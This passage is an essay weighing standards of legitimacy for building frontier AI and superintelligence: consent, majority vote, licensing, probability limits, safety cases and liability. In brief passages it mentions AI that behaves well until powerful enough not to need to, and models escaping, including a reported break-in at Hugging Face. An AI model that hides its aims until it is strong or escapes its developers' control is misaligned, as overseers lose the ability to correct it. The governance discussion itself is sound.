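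The same goes for superintelligence. Suppose building it now would be a mistake, and each of five companies has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41%. With ten companies it is 65%. The company that most overestimates the safety of building it determines the outcome. If the five companies had to decide by majority vote, the chance of going ahead by mistake would be less than 1%.

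Real companies don't judge independently, so these figures are too high, but other factors push the opposite way. People who think the risk is terrible rarely start AI companies, and those who come to think so may leave, as Jacob Coxon did. Others may be forced out. When OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026, one of them said it was for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). If that is true, the people left to decide will be more optimistic than others who know the subject. Once the most optimistic company has started, the rest can argue that somebody is building the technology anyway.

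Giving everyone a veto produces the opposite mistake. If a system would be good to build, and each of five companies has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, requiring all five to agree would block it 41% of the time. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg therefore suggest that people who can act alone should hold back when most of the others would, for instance by discussing the evidence and following a majority vote.

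A company deciding whether a superintelligence is safe has much more reason to defer to others than Galileo did. Deferring might have silenced him and many later people who turned out to be right, but astronomers could have corrected him if he had been wrong. A company that wrongly decides a superintelligence is safe may leave nobody to correct it. The company would also need to choose carefully whom to defer to, because in a vote among the five companies, all the voters would already have decided to build AI.

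## What standard of legitimacy should frontier AI development meet?

A company willing to defer to others still needs to know what would count as permission. There are at least seven answers, each a test that a developer either passes or fails.

Three hypothetical systems help to compare standards of legitimacy. The first is a modest upgrade that makes an existing model somewhat better at writing and coding. The second could automate AI research and so help design its successors. The third has a 5% chance of causing human extinction, according to its developers, which means 400 million expected deaths.

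### Permission from everyone, or from most people

The strictest rule is that a company may build a system only if everyone the system puts at risk agrees. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, list the consent of the people affected among the criteria that organisations can use for accepting a risk. Hardly anyone defends a rule of unanimity for AI. It is attractive because nobody would die from a risk they had refused to accept. But almost every system carries some risk, so a single refusal would block even the modest upgrade. A defender could exempt negligible risks, which would allow the upgrade, but any one of eight billion people could still block the other two systems.

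We may lose less from those vetoes than it seems. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that powerful tools under human control could transform medicine and science without anyone building superintelligence. But he doesn't want to rule out superintelligence forever. He thinks humanity as a whole should deliberately decide whether to build it, and requiring unanimity would in practice decide against it in advance.

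Häggström proposes that nobody should build superintelligence without informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population, because building it would be "the most momentous action ever in the history of humanity". He doesn't define a solid majority, but two-thirds of all adults would be a natural reading. Under this standard, the modest upgrade wouldn't need a vote. The system that automates research is harder to place, because it isn't a superintelligence but might produce one before anybody could organise a ballot.

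This rule allows a majority to approve something terrible. If two-thirds of voters accepted a 5% risk of extinction, or even a 50% risk, the company would pass the test. Häggström could reply that informed voters would never accept such risks, since he doubts that most people would accept even 1%. But if that prediction turned out to be wrong, the people who lost the vote would have no protection.

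### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers would build such AI safely and keep it under control, and until there was "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch on 22 October 2025, when the signatories also included Steve Bannon. The statement now has 71,390 signatures.

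Both conditions are needed because scientists can't give permission on the public's behalf, and public enthusiasm doesn't make a machine safe. Under this standard, unlike Häggström's rule, a company that won a worldwide vote would still fail if most experts thought its system was uncontrollable.

However, the wording doesn't specify how many scientists must agree or which public has to buy in. Buy-in is also weaker than consent, since people can buy into something because of good advertising. The Future of Life Institute used the stronger term when it announced the Statement, complaining that companies were going ahead without "broad public consent". *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI and remembers hearing things there like "We need to sell the public on AGI" (human-level AI), because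 otherwise people would be angry and stop the company from building it. His recollection is a good reason to ask how a company obtained its buy-in.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write America's AI Action Plan, argues against the ban on superintelligence in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a debate with Max Tegmark. He thinks any legal definition of superintelligence would cover systems we should want, such as one that solved the open problems in mathematics and sped up science without threatening anybody. He also argues that nobody can tell whether a superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. A ban would therefore need an exception for some approved group, which would then have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world.

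Tegmark replies that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". According to thezvi, the Statement covers only actions with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence, so ordinary AI development could continue. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues address the monopoly objection in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They argue that on the present path perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence, so the race concentrates power more than a ban would.

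But the agreement that Scher and colleagues designed to put the Statement into practice partly confirms Ball's fears. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for R1, so even a modest upgrade would be illegal if it needed a new training run on today's scale. A council led by the United States and China would govern the agreement. The conditions that Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting the ban include scientific consensus but not public buy-in, so a farmer in Malawi would have no more say in ending the ban than he now has in the race.

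A reader of thezvi's blog asks whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, has ever met both conditions. Recombinant DNA came fairly close in Cambridge, where scientists had agreed on precautions before residents approved the work. The city passed its law two years after the Asilomar conference, so conditions like these needn't amount to a permanent ban.

### A licence from a public body

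Under a licensing rule, a company may not proceed until a public body that answers to voters has examined its system and approved it. Tegmark favours this approach because nobody would have to define superintelligence. The law would list the harms that society won't accept, and the company would have to convince independent experts with no financial stake that its system was unlikely to cause them. Most people already expect this of medicines and aircraft.

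Tegmark's main example is thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that caused severe birth defects. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration refused to approve it because the evidence for its safety was too weak, and it harmed very few babies in the United States but thousands in countries that had allowed it. Tegmark wrongly says that it harmed more than 100,000 American babies, but the true story supports his argument better.

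Ball objects that nobody can prove a negative. Aviation regulators check whether the metal in a plane's turbine blades meets a technical standard and whether the blades' maker manages risk properly; they don't ask the manufacturer to prove that the plane will never crash. An AI model has no comparable list of parts. Tegmark accepts this description of aviation but says that the manufacturer must still show how many hours the plane will fly, on average, before something fails. His reply works only if somebody can estimate the equivalent figure for AI.

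A licence also establishes who decides, but not how much danger they may allow. A regulator could approve the 5% system because a rival country was about to build one. In an interview with Wiblin, Ball predicts that near-term politics and economics will drive AI policy more than long-term risk will. If he is right, a regulator might delay a harmless upgrade because it threatened jobs and approve a dangerous system because it promised growth. And a national regulator could, at best, authorise a risk only to its own citizens.

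### A limit on the probability of catastrophe

The public could remove some of this discretion by setting a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe in advance. A company would pass only if it could show that the probability was below that limit. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies have strong incentives to decide afterwards that whatever risk they found is acceptable, and a limit fixed beforehand makes this harder.

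Regulators in other industries have used such numbers for decades. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. At that limit, a plane that flies 90,000 hours in its lifetime would have about a one-in-11,000 chance of such a failure.

British nuclear regulators consider the risk from a power station unacceptable if it gives a member of the public more than a one-in-10,000 chance of death per year, and broadly acceptable if that chance is below one in a million. Between those limits, the operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, which means taking every further safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

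Many regulators also set stricter limits for accidents that kill many people at once. Under the Dutch nuclear rule, the limit is 10⁻⁵/*N*² a year for an accident that kills 10 × *N* people. That allows a one-in-100,000 chance each year of an accident that kills ten people, but only a one-in-a-billion chance of one that kills 1,000. Nobody designed the formula for extinction, but for eight billion deaths it would give a limit of about 1.6 × 10⁻²³ a year, and no company could ever show that it met that limit.

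These numbers are less scientific than they look. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators set them by looking at the risks people already take, copying other industries, or comparing costs with benefits. Most seem to have copied other industries. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable annual probability ranges from one in a million for transporting dangerous substances in Britain to one in 100 billion for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. Copying a limit from another industry doesn't secure the public's permission either, although American nuclear regulators did consult the public on theirs.

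Different methods give very different risk limits for AI. Aaronson's 2% limit is 20,000 times the one-in-a-million figure that many regulators use for a person's annual risk of death. Koessler and colleagues think a limit can be higher when the benefits are greater, so a limit between the two wouldn't be absurd. The 5% system exceeds both Aaronson's limit and the regulators' figure. Even spread evenly over ten years, its risk would be about 50 times the level that British nuclear regulators call unacceptable.

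When asked to estimate the chance of doom, Ball said 0.01%. He later explained that he had made the number up on the spot because he considers the concept unserious. Spread over ten years, that is one in 100,000 a year. This falls between the two British thresholds, so a company that agreed with Ball would still have to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable.

### Who has to prove what

Koessler and colleagues recommend starting with a limit on the probability of a harm, such as terrorists using a model to cause a given number of deaths. They don't want companies to obey the limit mechanically, because nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably. Analysts would trace the steps from what a model can do to the harm, and work out how capable the model could become before the risk exceeded the limit. Companies would mainly test for that level of capability, which is easier to measure than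 risk. A company whose risk estimate exceeded the limit might have to notify a regulator, which could have a veto. Koessler and colleagues want companies to begin experimenting with limits now, but regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set them.

When evidence is limited, the burden of proof can decide the result. If nobody can tell whether a risk is above or below one in a million, a company that must show it is below has to stop, but the company may carry on if a regulator must show it is above. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, put the burden on the developer, who must argue from evidence that a system is safe enough. Until then, everyone else may assume it isn't. In their example, a developer has to show that the chance of an event killing at least 1,000 people is below one in ten million a year.

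It seems fair to ask this of developers, since they choose to create the risk, profit from it and know most about their own systems. Ball would say that an impossible burden of proof amounts to a ban. That is true for the 5% system, but it is hardly an objection to the standard. The burden needn't be impossible for the modest upgrade. Buhl and colleagues sketch one argument a developer could make, which is that the system isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe even if it tried. This argument gets harder to make as models improve, and a company may be tempted to produce a low estimate of the risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest having outside assessors each judge only one step of a possible disaster, such as whether a terrorist could obtain a pathogen.

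Two years later, much of this was still missing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that companies still mostly define unacceptable risk by what a model can do, without clearly linking those capabilities to how much harm would follow. Companies also often leave out the safety margins that European guidance calls for. There are no historical data on humans losing control of AI, and outsiders know very little about how companies decide to use a new model internally.

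Companies also measure a new model's risk from different starting points, some from their own previous model and others from a competitor's. If each upgrade made a company's models 20% more dangerous, no single step would look alarming, but after 20 upgrades the models would be about 38 times as dangerous. Ziosi and colleagues warn that nobody may notice the total risk rising.

There is also no agreed way to add up different dangers. American rocket regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast, but later replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million. AI companies mostly judge hacking, biological weapons and other dangers separately, so a system could pass every test even if its total risk were too high.

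Ziosi and colleagues question whether safety cases suit AI, because engineers developed the method for mature technologies and it can't rule out dangers that nobody has thought of. This is a good reason to distrust a safety case that concludes a system is safe enough, but it doesn't justify a company going ahead without one.

### Reasons that each person could accept

A company could meet a probability limit and still treat people unfairly, for example if its system were quite safe but made its shareholders immensely rich and put half the world out of work. Under another standard, a company may proceed only if it can justify the risk to each person who bears it, which would normally mean giving everyone a fair share of the benefits and compensating anyone it harms. Scanlon's contractualism and Hansson's demand that risk-taking work to everyone's advantage both support a rule of this kind.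 *The perpetual technological cage*, by a signatory of the Statement, argues similarly that unless superintelligence comes from a global consensus, everyone will share the risks but not the benefits.

Compensation is the weak point, as the nuclear industry shows. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) explain that a 1957 American law caps liability for a nuclear accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. The law helps victims get paid quickly but does nothing to limit the damage. If an accident did 100 times as much damage as the cap covered, victims would recover 1% of their losses, and after an extinction they would recover nothing.

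A company could instead share the benefits before it builds anything more dangerous, for example by giving every country cheap access to its medicines and a stake in its profits. This would answer the complaint that only shareholders gain. It would do little to justify the 5% system, since a farmer who receives £1,000 a year from the company would still have good reason to object to a 5% chance that its AI kills his family.

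People will also disagree about what is justifiable, as the patient with motor neurone disease and her healthy neighbour may. Somebody has to judge these disagreements, so this standard can guide regulators and voters but can't replace them.

### Ordinary law and company promises

The least demanding standard requires a company only to obey existing law and follow its own safety policy. Ball comes closest to defending it. He prefers practical, incremental improvements to sweeping new powers, and suspects that none of the leading companies would release a model that looked capable of overthrowing the government.

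This standard has more force than it seems to. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 American case in which a tugboat without a working radio receiver lost its cargo. Most tugboats didn't have one, but the court still found the owner negligent because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo. If courts treat AI companies the same way, a company can't excuse itself by showing that its competitors are just as careless. Voluntary standards could become evidence of what a reasonable company would have done.

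But courts usually award damages after an accident, when it may be too late. A company also can't lose more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is no stronger for a disaster that kills a billion people than for one that bankrupts the company. Defenders of liability can reply that small accidents come first, and that lawsuits and insurers will make companies more careful before a large one. That is plausible for hacking, where small accidents have already happened, but much less plausible for a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough that it no longer needs to.

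Companies that govern themselves can also comply formally while overlooking uncomfortable knowledge. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found such "strategic overlooking" in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster of 2011. In addition to ordinary law, they want companies to document their safety work much more fully, and suggest that a federal body should certify it.

### Three systems, seven verdicts

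| Standard | Modest upgrade | System that automates AI research | System with a 5% risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's consent | Fails, unless negligible risks are exempt | Fails | Fails |
| Solid majority of the world | No vote needed | Unclear, as it isn't yet a superintelligence | Fails now, but would pass if voters approved |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Passes, if the ban is narrow | Probably fails | Fails, if it is a superintelligence |
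| Public licence | Passes after a light review | Up to the regulator | Up to the regulator |
| Limit on probability | Passes, if its maker can show the risk is low | Fails until its maker can show this | Fails |
| Justifiable to each person | Passes, if it does little harm | Fails, unless the benefits are shared | Fails on most views |
| Ordinary law and self-governance | Passes | Passes | Passes, at least for training in the US |

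The last row is the most serious problem for any of the standards. A rule that lets a company build a system it believes has a one-in-20 chance of killing everyone can't be the right rule for that system, even if it works well for the upgrade.

The Statement covers only superintelligence, so a narrower system that designed plagues could remain legal even if it carried a 5% risk of extinction. Häggström's rule wouldn't require a vote on it either. A probability limit would cover it, because the limit depends on the danger rather than the system's intelligence.

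However, a probability limit could easily miss a system that automates research. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit might cover only the harms that come directly from building or using a system. A system that automates research might only write code, and if one of its successors killed everyone, its makers could say that a different model caused the harm. A limit would therefore have to cover harms from the systems that a model is likely to help create.

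### Should the standard rise with the stakes?

Aguirre would require extensive guarantees for the most dangerous systems and much less for weaker or more specialised ones. This tiered approach could combine several of the standards. Ordinary law would be enough for modest upgrades. A system that could automate AI research would need a licence, and its makers would have to show that it met a limit set by the public. A superintelligence would have to meet that limit and also win a worldwide vote, so that neither an optimistic regulator nor a reckless majority could approve it alone.

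It is hard to decide which category a system belongs in before anyone knows what it can do. Koessler and colleagues suggest using the amount of training computation as a first filter, because it is easy to measure, and then testing the model's abilities. But a fixed filter soon goes out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²² in five years, and the filter would miss it.

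Companies also have an interest in calling every new system a modest upgrade, so "modest" would have to mean modest compared with the systems that existed on a fixed date, not with last month's model. When nobody can tell which category a system belongs in, the burden of proof is a reason to put it in the more dangerous one. Delaying some harmless systems is a real drawback of this approach, but a regulator can correct that mistake once it has better evidence.

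### Training or release?

Any system that could be dangerous while still in the laboratory should have to meet the standard before training begins. Thieves can steal an unreleased model, its makers can use it for their own research, and it may escape, as OpenAI's models showed when they broke into Hugging Face. Scher and colleagues add that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones, which requires more intrusive inspection. They therefore want development to stop before anyone trains a system that can automate AI research.

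Ball's objection is strongest here, because a company can't test a model it hasn't trained. If the rule required complete proof of safety in advance, nobody could learn enough to meet it. Buhl and colleagues mainly discuss decisions to deploy a system, but note that a safety case can also inform the decision to begin training.

One way around the problem is to give permission in stages. A company could train a model to an agreed level of ability in a sealed facility, then stop, let outsiders test it, and apply for permission to continue. The tests might take a few days for the modest upgrade. Permission to train the system that automates research would not include permission to use it on the next model. The makers of the 5% system shouldn't begin, since they already believe that their system fails. Further tests would be useful only if they could make it safer without building the dangerous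 version.

Staged permission works only if a company can stop training before the system becomes dangerous. A company that expects a system's abilities to jump suddenly can't promise that, so the agreed level would have to be well below the point of danger.

### If rivals ignore the standard

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years. They conclude that a halt must cover every country, but a company might instead conclude that it needn't stop until every country does.

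A company comes no closer to meeting a standard of legitimacy when a rival ignores it. If a company in Beijing goes ahead without a worldwide vote, a company in California still lacks the consent that such a vote could give. Koessler and colleagues identify a similar problem in measuring risk. If a company assumes that its competitors will build something just as dangerous, it can report that its own system adds almost no risk, and so can every competitor. A risk limit should therefore apply to the total risk, or at least should not become easier for a company to meet because its competitors are reckless.

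A company's excuse that a worse rival would build transformative AI first counts for more on the view that a risk must be justifiable to each person, because justification depends on the alternatives. But the company shouldn't be the only judge of whether the excuse is true.

A developer in this position has some honest options. It can promise to stop if named rivals also stop, and let inspectors check its compliance. It can publish its own estimate of the risk and ask its legislature whether the country should race at all. If lawmakers say yes, the company will at least have authorisation from one country. If they refuse or never answer, it should not build the 5% system, even if somebody else might.

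Rivals may also be more willing to agree than a company supposes. The head of the Chinese AI company Zhipu signed the Statement on Superintelligence. In a discussion transcribed by Pekingnology, the Chinese expert Zeng Yi described it as something he and his colleague Xue Lan had raised together with Tegmark. Their support doesn't bind the Chinese government, but it suggests that some people in China would consider stopping. Scher and colleagues would start with smaller steps, such as transparency measures, and build up to a full agreement as trust grew.

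Even a company that paused alone for six months would have time to ask people what they think, since the board in Cambridge needed only several months.
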